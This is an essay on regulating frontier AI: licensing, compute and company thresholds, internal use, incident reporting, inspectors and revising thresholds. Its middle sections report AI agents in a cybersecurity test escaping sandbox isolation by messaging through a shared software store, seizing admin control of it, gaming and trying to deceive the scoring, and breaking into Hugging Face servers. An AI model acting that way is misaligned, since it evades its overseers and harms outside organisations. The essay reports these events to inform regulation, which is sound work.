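*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including academics and AI company staff, makes the standard argument for licensing. It identifies three features of frontier models that make ordinary regulation difficult. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. Developers have trouble preventing misuse of a model that many people can use. And abilities spread quickly, because others can copy, steal or download a model. A regulator that waits for harm and then punishes the developer may therefore be too late to contain the harm.

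"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes that governments help set safety standards, require registration and reporting so that officials can see what developers are doing, and enforce the standards. The standards would include assessing risks before release, letting outside experts examine the model, and monitoring it afterwards. Licensing is one option for enforcement, alongside giving a supervisor power to investigate and fine. The paper points to aviation, drugs and banking, where companies need approval before they can expose the public to a serious risk. A licence to release a model is more familiar. A licence to train one is more intrusive, but it would also cover the risks of a model being stolen or used internally before release.

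The strongest reason to require a licence is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Tests of frontier models often leave it unclear whether a model gives an attacker serious help, and under a licence the developer has to resolve that doubt before going ahead. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Commerce Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk before stopping a model, and would have to justify the order at a hearing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. Anthropic's draft would put more of the burden on the government. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide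 every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators.

A licensing office would need a standard for deciding when a model is safe enough, and nobody has a good one. The FRONTIER Act's standard for evaluators requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that might cure several diseases but has a small, unknown chance of helping to start a pandemic could pass or fail depending on who estimated the benefits and the risk. The lack of a good standard weakens the case for licences today, but it also weakens the case for letting developers decide, since they would have to make the same estimates and would profit from finding the model safe enough.

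### Who benefits from a class

Economists have worried about regulatory capture at least since 1971, when George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In AI, the usual objection is that large companies want strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Huxiu raises this objection to Anthropic's draft. By its count, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI currently meet the framework's conditions, and a later entrant would have to pay for a safety team, outside evaluation and a reporting system from the start. Huxiu adds that such requirements could go straight into government tenders, for which Anthropic already has the paperwork. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is consistent with this objection. The company wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, which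 implies that complying would cost them little extra.

Still, start-ups are exempt from most of these duties, and a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue can afford a compliance team. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million shortly before SB 53 passed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The objection is much stronger against a licence. A young company can write a safety framework in a few weeks, but it would have to wait for an official to approve a licence, and established companies would have the staff and contacts to influence the requirements.

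Capture can also make rules weaker. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but they could certify themselves and would not have to meet any government standard. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted by Hashim, predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators and let the government revoke a licence if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But developers would still choose their own evaluators. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the government assign one evaluator for each type of risk. That would remove evaluators' incentive to please a client, though a company could try to influence whoever makes the assignments.

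Critics also object that the boundaries are arbitrary. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, argues that the definitions have no strong technical basis and that equally capable models may end up under different rules. The evidence on efficiency shows that this is true. But all legal lines, including speed limits and voting ages, are somewhat arbitrary, so what matters is how much harm a mistake does. A mistake that makes a developer file one report under SB 53 could delay a harmless model for months under a licensing law. The EU's rules allow corrections in both directions. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they could exempt harmless models but not bring in dangerous ones.

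The most convincing objection to the laws now in force is that they allow box-ticking. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could comply by publishing a statement that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. An audit does not fix this if the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own framework, because a company with an empty framework would pass easily.

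Scott Singer and colleagues defend the approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. They see the law as a way to collect evidence for later legislation, with companies designing their own safety practices and government checking their claims. They accept that California must strengthen the checking, and they consider it an open question which companies the law should cover. Their defence works as long as somebody reads the reports and acts on them. If nobody does, the reports may do some harm by giving the impression that the government has the problem under control.

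### Regulating the company instead of the model

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, identified by something like their yearly spending on AI research or computing. Definitions based on a model's characteristics go out of date quickly, and an agency would struggle to keep updating them. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers as companies, partly because financial products change faster than anyone can write rules for each one.

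A company test also makes sense because many of the dangers come from how a company behaves across all its work, such as how well it protects its models from theft and what it lets them do inside its own systems. The test removes most of the reason to finish a training run just below a threshold. It also handles two of the invented companies well, because a spending line of $1 billion a year would cover both the retailer and the secretive laboratory, whatever their training runs looked like and whether or not they sold anything.

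But spending has to be defined as carefully as compute. A carmaker could exceed a spending threshold by developing self-driving software that has no bearing on biological weapons. A company could evade the threshold by recording AI salaries under another heading or splitting its research among several legal entities. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together to prevent such splitting. A spending threshold could also distort the industry, as size-based banking rules do, although a company that wants to lead in AI can hardly spend much less.

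The more serious weakness is that a test designed to identify the largest companies would not cover a small company doing something dangerous. A specialised biological model, for example, might cost less than $1 million to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore works best for dangers that appear first at the companies that spend the most, and a legislature worried about cheap models would need separate rules for them.

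A start-up that fine-tunes an open model would fall below any company-level threshold high enough to exempt other start-ups, even if its fine-tuning removed every safeguard. A law could address that danger only by requiring the company that released the original model to test, before release, what others could do with the model's parameters.

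## Finding the risks the measures miss

A start-up that strips the safeguards from an open model can stay below every compute, revenue and spending threshold. Lowering the thresholds would cover thousands of harmless developers and still miss dangers unrelated to size. Regulators therefore need a way to look for dangers that the thresholds don't cover.

Regulators can list the routes by which AI could cause serious harm, noting for each who acts, which model they use, where it runs and who gets hurt. They can then work out whether any measure they collect would cross a threshold before the harm occurred, and whether another law already gives someone the power to prevent it. Inspectors spend their time on the routes where neither is true. Engineers do something similar in failure mode and effects analysis, rating each possible fault in a machine by how severe it is, how likely it is and how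 easily existing checks would detect it.

Random inspection is a poor substitute for the list. If 1,000 models fall below a threshold and 5 of them are dangerous, an office that examines 20 at random has about a 10 percent chance of picking at least one of the dangerous ones. A few random checks are still worthwhile, because the list includes only dangers somebody has thought of.

The table applies the method to four routes.

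| Route to harm | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Licensing category | Other law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised biological model | No, unless biology has its own lower line | Only if the developer has adopted one | No | Weapons and pathogen laws, at the laboratory stage |
| Many agents acting together | Identifies the developer but not the risk | Partly, but tests usually score agents separately | Identifies the developer but not the risk | Computer-crime law, after the event |
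| Use inside the laboratory | Yes, if duties begin before release | Partly, under company policies | Yes in California, disputed in the EU | Little |
| Slow or spread-out harm | No | No | Only if it takes account of the number of users | Consumer, product and discrimination law |

### A model trained on DNA

Evo 2, for example, is a specialised model that falls below the general compute thresholds. The Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California, released it with several partners in February 2025. It predicts the next letter in a stretch of DNA much as a language model predicts the next word. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters. If each letter counts as a token, the simple formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

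That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about a forty-fifth of California's. It is 22 times the threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked order and about twice the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, although the treaty's international body might have exempted the model as medical research.

Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, so the model performs poorly on them. But anyone can download the parameters and train the model further. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. The research could lead to new treatments for infections, and it required a skilled laboratory. Someone with similar skills who wanted to cause harm might try the same with a different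 virus.

No licensing category in force would have covered the model. The European Commission's guidelines expect a general-purpose model to generate language, images or video, so a DNA model is probably outside that class. The Commission can designate models below 10^25, but only if they are general-purpose. The capability thresholds in company policies mostly describe a model that advises people, and they bind only the companies that wrote them. A good test would also be hard to design, since the most direct way to check whether a model can design a dangerous virus is to make the virus.

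Other laws apply once someone needs physical materials. Making a biological weapon is a crime, and American laboratories need government approval to hold listed pathogens. Many companies that sell made-to-order DNA check orders against known dangerous sequences, but a newly designed sequence may not resemble any of them. Inspectors would probably achieve more by testing those checks than by examining every small biological model. A separate compute threshold for biology would still be useful, because officials would at least know which models exist.

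### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each AI agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, known as a flag. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of them.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and other agents. But all the agents fetched software from the same internal store. Some agents that were stuck noticed traces of others there and began leaving messages in folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, five days after the main message board began.

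Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they tried to deceive it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group. About 700 agents eventually attacked Hugging Face, apparently hoping that material stored there would show how the scoring worked. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

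METR concluded that the agents reached some milestones together that none could have reached alone. This is a problem for rules that measure models one at a time, because a model's training compute is the same whether one copy is running or 1,200. About 95 percent of the agents used a research model that OpenAI describes as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that the rest used. Officials could therefore have used a compute threshold to identify OpenAI as a company to watch, but the compute total would not have shown them what its agents might do together.

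Capability thresholds come closer to catching the risk, since the agents were taking a capability test when they escaped. But a test that scores each agent separately does not measure what a thousand of them can do with a shared folder. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that Astra, an upcoming system, may have reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. The break-in came from a different unreleased model. To measure what groups can do, testers would have to vary how many agents run, how long they run and how they can communicate.

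Licensing would not have helped much more. OpenAI was already a large frontier developer under SB 53, but California said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Laws against computer intrusion cover the damage, but prosecutors usually have to show that a person intended it.

### Models used only inside the laboratory

OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applied to that model, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into use. It also exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research.

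Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had worked through both before the break-in. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that testing a model is exempt only until the company puts the model to work internally. This argument relies on a recital that treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The same recital exempts some purely internal uses, so it also supports the opposite reading. The Act also refers to a company's own use "in the Union", so it may not cover a model used only in California.

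Pistillo reads the scientific exemption narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals law. That law has lighter rules for scientific research done under controlled conditions on less than a tonne of a substance a year, and separate rules for product development. By this reasoning, the exemption would cover a small model built to study deception but not a large one that helps engineers build the next product. The analogy is sensible, but no court has adopted it.

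The Commission told MLex (2026) that it would judge each incident separately, and that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". MLex also notes that the testing exemption does not cover real-world tests. The Commission could argue that the test stopped being exempt when the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, although the Act's drafters were probably thinking of deliberate field trials.

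Anthropic disclosed a similar incident, in which a Claude model attacked three organisations during testing. In October the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess risk during internal research. A developer must manage the risks of a covered model throughout its life, so that argument is much easier to make about GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI had already put it on the European market, than about the research model.

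California's law is clearer because it mentions internal use. Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, but the legal text on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule. Officials learn only about risks the company has assessed. If OpenAI had never considered that agents might leave each other notes, a complete summary could still have omitted this behavior. Few companies have to submit these summaries. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found in January that OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer.

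A compute threshold suits internal models better than the other routes, since a developer knows the total training compute before anyone uses the model. To cover these models, the rule only needs to start the duty when training ends rather than when the model goes on sale.

### Harm that never becomes an incident

California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* points out that the harm must come from a single incident. Suppose a popular chatbot gives poor financial advice that costs 50 million people $40 each over a year. The losses total $2 billion, but no single incident caused them.

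A capability threshold could direct attention away from the harm done when people give a model a job it is too weak to do. A small, cheap model with many users can do more of this damage than a more capable one with few users, so the number of users is a better guide to this risk than compute or test scores. The EU AI Act takes this into account to some extent. A general-purpose model's reach can justify designating it as posing systemic risk, and the Act presumes a large reach at 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

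Existing law covers more of this route than of the other three. Consumer protection, product liability and discrimination law all apply to harms far below $1 billion, but somebody has to connect the harm to its cause. That can be difficult, as it was with the painkiller Vioxx, which doctors prescribed to millions of people from 1999. Heart attacks are common among older patients, so an individual case gave a doctor little reason to suspect the drug. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial found that patients taking it had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those taking a placebo.

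Incident reports are a weak way to find harms like these. Agencies need to compare users with similar people who don't use the system, or compare results before and after it arrived, as the Australian foresters did with their first and second crops of pines. A frontier AI law could help by giving consumer and health agencies access to usage data, without trying to define every slow harm itself.

### Warnings that went nowhere

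OpenAI's staff had noticed much of the July problem beforehand. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the software store to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The store crashed on 4 July, and the investigation found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

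An engineer who watches agents every day may recognise notes on a file server as a bad sign. This is practical knowledge in Scott's sense, and compute totals and test scores don't capture it.

Incident reports could give officials some of that knowledge if the law required developers to report near misses. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The June alert was far from serious enough to qualify. When the law passed, only three of 13 companies in a recent Stanford study regularly reported incidents voluntarily, according to CalMatters (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation says California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Europe did no better in July. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member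 on AI, told The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

Aviation has a better system, in which NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and mistakes from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. It now receives roughly 100,000 a year. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. People report more freely because NASA does not punish anyone. Singer and colleagues want California to get enough information about serious AI incidents, and one way to do this would be to have a body with no enforcement role collect reports of near misses. Any waiver of penalties should not extend to a company that repeatedly ignores the same warning.

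### Protecting the people who speak up

Whistleblowers can report risks that their employer would rather leave out. SB 53 gives special protections to employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself, but only if they are responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents. Transformer calls this group ambiguously defined. A researcher who came across the message board while training a model might not qualify, and would also have needed to see a link between some odd folder names and 50 deaths. The law thus applies its catastrophe threshold to whistleblowing too, although whistleblowing is the channel most likely to reveal the risks that the threshold misses.

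Legislators also weakened the bill before Governor Newsom signed it. According to the San Francisco Public Press, they cut the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and removed the requirement for outside audits. The EU has since opened confidential channels for employees and users, as JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports. This is a better design because the person who notices a problem may not work in safety, or even for the company.

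### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the July attack is the best public test so far of putting outside evaluators inside a company. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke with nine of its researchers and eventually received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

The return visits allowed the team to correct a mistake. During the first two visits, they had only about 285 records, chosen for signs of the attack, and they thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, referred to a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. A reviewer with only a written summary might never have discovered the mistake.

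OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed their reason for the attack.

The arrangement had serious limits. OpenAI agreed to only seven questions, none of which covered the quality of its safeguards or its plans for fixing them. It could redact any non-public information, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the report. The evaluators could not question the research model. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of it, and could not rule out that it had misled them. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging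 companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions in drafting the report.

A fuller investigation would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the proposed fixes addressed the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A company has little reason to allow such an investigation voluntarily after an embarrassing incident, so a law would probably have to require it.

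### Inspectors who can follow a hunch

European officials have more freedom than METR had. They can demand technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes. An inspector who heard about the folder names from one engineer could ask another what they meant. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU was adding 38 people to the office that does this work.

There is little evidence yet of how well this works for AI. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and four months later it was still assessing the companies' replies about the summer's attacks. The Next Web reports that the office and its outside evaluators have also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Without access and staff, the office can make little use of its right to inspect models.

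Critics can reasonably object that judgement is harder to check than a number. A developer can calculate whether its training run exceeds 10^25 operations and challenge an official who gets the sum wrong, but it cannot easily disprove an inspector's feeling that something is odd. Two inspectors may treat the same laboratory differently, and a government could use vague suspicions to harass a company it dislikes.

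Inspectors can also be too lenient. In November 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that its owner could look for cracks. The owner asked for more time, and the commission let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining, so a fixed deadline would have been safer than the judgement of experienced officials. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money.

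The decision was also hard to check afterwards. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the commission had generally not documented how it applied its own guidance when it allowed the delay. AI inspectors should have to write down their reasons, and a second team could re-examine some of their cases without seeing the first team's conclusions. Regular rotation would help keep inspectors from becoming too friendly with one company. Safeguards should be stronger for inspectors with more power. Few are needed for an inspector who can only ask questions or require another week of tests, but one who can stop a training run for months should have to publish reasons and defend them in a quick appeal.

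## Revising a measure or giving it up

When inspectors find a dangerous model below a compute threshold, officials can deal with that model alone, move the threshold or abandon it. Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional in 2024 that the threshold would not work for long whether officials moved it or kept it. If they raised it as the largest training runs grew, the rule would cover only a few big companies, while smaller developers would soon reach the same abilities with much less compute. If they held it at about 10^26 operations, more developers would cross it as computing got cheaper, and the government would end up overseeing much of the industry.

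As evidence, Ball cited an open model Cohere had just released, which outperformed the original GPT-4 with roughly an eighteenth of its parameters, and a single rack of Nvidia's newest chips, which had as much computing power as a government supercomputer from 2022 that filled a building. JD Supra cites a later projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 training operations by 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

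So far the fixed American threshold has instead covered too few models. Anthropic's disclosure showed that the 10^26 threshold missed most of the company's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, the kind of failure Ball expected from raising the number. Keeping the number fixed can lead to covering too many models or too few, because cheaper computing pushes models over the threshold while better methods let developers stay under it.

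Ball also argued that the largest companies already took safety seriously and tested their models heavily, so a rule covering only them would probably add little. OpenAI missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, which is a good reason to disagree.

### Lowering the line, adding conditions or covering fewer firms

A regulator could lower the threshold each year to keep covering the same abilities. But if methods improve threefold a year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today will cost about $5 million in three years, even at today's rental prices. Many start-ups could pay that. Erben and colleagues warn that lowering the threshold would also bring in many old models, unless the rule exempted those built before a certain date. They would lower it only as a last resort. They add that an ability may become less dangerous as society builds defences, which is more plausible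 for hacking than for biology.

Adding conditions doesn't remove the trade-off either. If a model is regulated only when it meets both the original measure and a cost condition, small firms are spared but more of the cheap, dangerous models are missed. If meeting either one is enough, the rule covers more of those models but also burdens more small firms.

Covering only a few firms means accepting the first half of Ball's dilemma. Erben and colleagues make a similar choice about models. They want compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and other laws to deal with abilities that have spread. In 2025 they advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26. If the Commission had done so, most of Anthropic's 2026 models might no longer have been presumed to pose systemic risk, although its counting rules could have put some back above the threshold.

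No single threshold resolves the dilemma, because it would have to both detect new dangers at the frontier and control known ones that now take little compute to produce. A compute threshold with light duties can do the first, but the second needs specific controls, such as screening DNA orders or testing open models before release. Light duties also make it much less of a problem if the threshold covers many models, since 200 short notices would not seriously burden the industry the way 200 permits would.

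### How fast officials can change a number

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. The Act, as shown on the Commission's *Article 51* page, directs the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act as technology develops. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects, normally within three months.

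The Commission has been slow to use this power. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported in the summer of 2025 that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that prioritized reviewing the threshold but set aside work on the other criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) found in April that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one. In early December the threshold was still 10^25.

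Meanwhile, the EU amended the Act itself. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave its final approval in June, about seven months after the Commission proposed the changes. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Amending the Act is normally the slower procedure, but it finished first because companies faced a deadline and the technical standards they needed were not ready.

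Those missing standards also weaken the case for Ball's preferred alternative, which relies heavily on technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first AI Act standard only in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

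California reviews its definitions every year. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can check it. All three favour a compute count. But the department must also consider whether "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the term often does not. Public comments were due by 1 June 2026, six months before that disclosure. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the first report.

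The department can only recommend changes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the Legislature has to adopt them, and that an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to the California State Assembly.

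| Method | Speed | Who decides | How interested parties could capture it | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | Months to years | Legislature | Lobbyists can reopen the whole law | The EU amended the AI Act but kept 10^25; New York narrowed its law within about three months |
| Delegated act, EU | Months | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Governments can protect their own companies; the Commission can delay | None |
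| Designating one model, EU | Probably weeks to months | Commission, sometimes after an alert from its scientific panel | A company or its government can press for leniency | No publicly known case |
| Yearly review, SB 53 | A year or more | Department recommends, Legislature decides | Opponents need only persuade legislators to do nothing | First report due 1 January 2027 |
| Automatic indexing | Immediate, once the data arrive | Whoever writes the formula | Developers can choose which data to reveal | None in the AI laws in force |
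| Expiry date | Fixed in advance | Legislature, by renewing or not | Opponents need only block renewal | No known case for a compute threshold |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Potentially fast | International bodies set up by the treaty | Powerful members can influence appointments and decisions | None; it is only a proposal |

### Indexing, expiry and control of research

An indexed threshold moves by formula, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues object that developers could not plan around it and that a leading company could reveal a very large run to raise the threshold. Indexing to the growth of training runs also does not account for better methods. If the EU had raised its 10^25 threshold fourfold every year from December 2023, it would now be 6.4 × 10^26, well above most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

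*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses indexing thresholds to effective compute, much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation. But published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency differ too much to write into a law.

An expiry date pushes legislators to review a rule, but the rule disappears if they fail to act. A US law that protected companies sharing information about cyberattacks lapsed in October 2025 during a government shutdown, although both parties broadly supported it. Congress revived it in November, but only briefly. It would be safer to put the expiry date only on the rule's numerical threshold. If officials did not set a new threshold by the deadline, the old one could drop to a tenth of its value, which would give companies a reason to want the review.

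Even a simple review date helps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey in which US agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so.

MIRI's draft treaty would go further, by letting its international bodies tighten the limits and restrict research on more efficient algorithms. The research restriction is the only one of these methods meant to slow the progress that makes the limits outdated. It would also be the hardest to enforce, because a few researchers can work on an algorithm without a large cluster, and a list of forbidden topics would show others which research to pursue. Deciding what scientists may study would also give officials much more power to abuse than adjusting a number does.

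### The case for leaving a crude rule alone

A crude rule that stays the same can work better than a refined one that keeps changing. Large training runs take two to six months, so a change mid-run can impose duties that the developer didn't plan for. Every revision also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rule. Regulators learn more from a stable threshold because they can watch for several years whether compute totals cluster below it. Several governments can also share a simple rule, as they came to share the metric system.

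This argument works best when a rule's errors stay about the same size, but the errors of a compute threshold grow as methods improve. The Reason Foundation, which likes SB 53 for its narrow scope, says the law's value will depend partly on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" current.

The sensible compromise is to keep the counting rules, reporting forms and review dates stable and change only the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing it twice a year, with officials publishing a likely range for future thresholds so that developers can plan. Twice a year seems too often for a reporting rule, where a slightly outdated threshold does little harm, but reasonable for a cap, where missing a single model could be a disaster.

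### Two American rules that ended suddenly

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed less than 15 months earlier. The Commerce Department had tested the order's reporting system in a pilot survey and proposed permanent rules in September 2024, but had not finalized them.

The order had covered few models, if any, because no publicly known model had exceeded 10^26 operations when the department proposed its rules. Its value lay mostly in covering later models. Four weeks after the revocation, xAI released Grok 3, which outside analysts estimated was above the threshold. Continued reporting would also have helped in the dispute over Anthropic's bill. Developers did not have to report models below 10^26, but officials could have inferred from the lack of a report that a model was probably below the threshold.

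The United States also lost its separate threshold for biological models and the Commerce Secretary's power to update both thresholds. Of the two, only the general threshold survived in state law.

The AI Diffusion Rule ended even sooner. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025 to control exports of advanced chips worldwide. The United States and 18 close allies faced few limits, while countries under an arms embargo remained largely cut off. Most others, including Poland, Switzerland and India, could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with more for approved data centre operators. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind it and not enforce it. The department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries subject to the cap.

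That complaint had some merit, since the categories treated several American allies as second-class customers. But enforcing the limits would have required officials to keep a running count of chips shipped to most of the world, a useful start on a registry. The rule would also have tested a form of indexing. It controlled exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted those weaker than the best open model, so the controls would have loosened as open models improved. The department then waited 18 months to address part of the same problem with its remote-access rule.

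Both rules depended on executive power, so officials could write them quickly and the next administration could end them just as quickly. A legislature can reduce the damage from such a reversal by putting the duty to keep records in a statute and letting officials set only the threshold. A new administration could then suspend the threshold without losing the data it would need to set a better one.

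### When to stop using a measure

Moving a threshold helps only if models above it are, on the whole, more dangerous than models below it. Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would stop working altogether if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them with post-training that takes little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025. Post-training has brought large gains since then, so it is worth running the same dangerous-capability tests every year on a sample of models from each side of the threshold. If the results are similar, a nearby threshold is unlikely to do better, and officials should use a different measure.

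Regulators also need enough staff to act on what they learn. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. If examining one model properly took three people ten weeks, 36 people working 44 weeks a year could examine about 50 models a year if they did nothing else. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement.

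The table lists signs that a rule is failing and what officials should do about each.

| Warning sign | What to check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reported compute totals bunch just below the line | Whether chip records match the reports | Punish false reports. If the totals are true, phase in the duties gradually |
| Dangerous models appear below the line | Whether they have a common cause, such as distillation or heavy post-training | Designate those models at once. Change the counting rule or the line if there is a common cause, and add a separate rule if the danger is specific to one field |
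| More models win exemptions each year | Whether the exempt models pass independent tests | Raise the line or lighten the duties if they do. If they do not, tighten the exemptions and publish the reasons for each |
| Incidents occur at firms the rule does not cover | Which condition left the firm out: compute, revenue, spending or release | Change that condition and leave the others alone |
| Nobody reads the reports | Whether any report in the past year led to a question, a test or a decision | Hire readers or ask for fewer reports. End the duty if its reports still change nothing |
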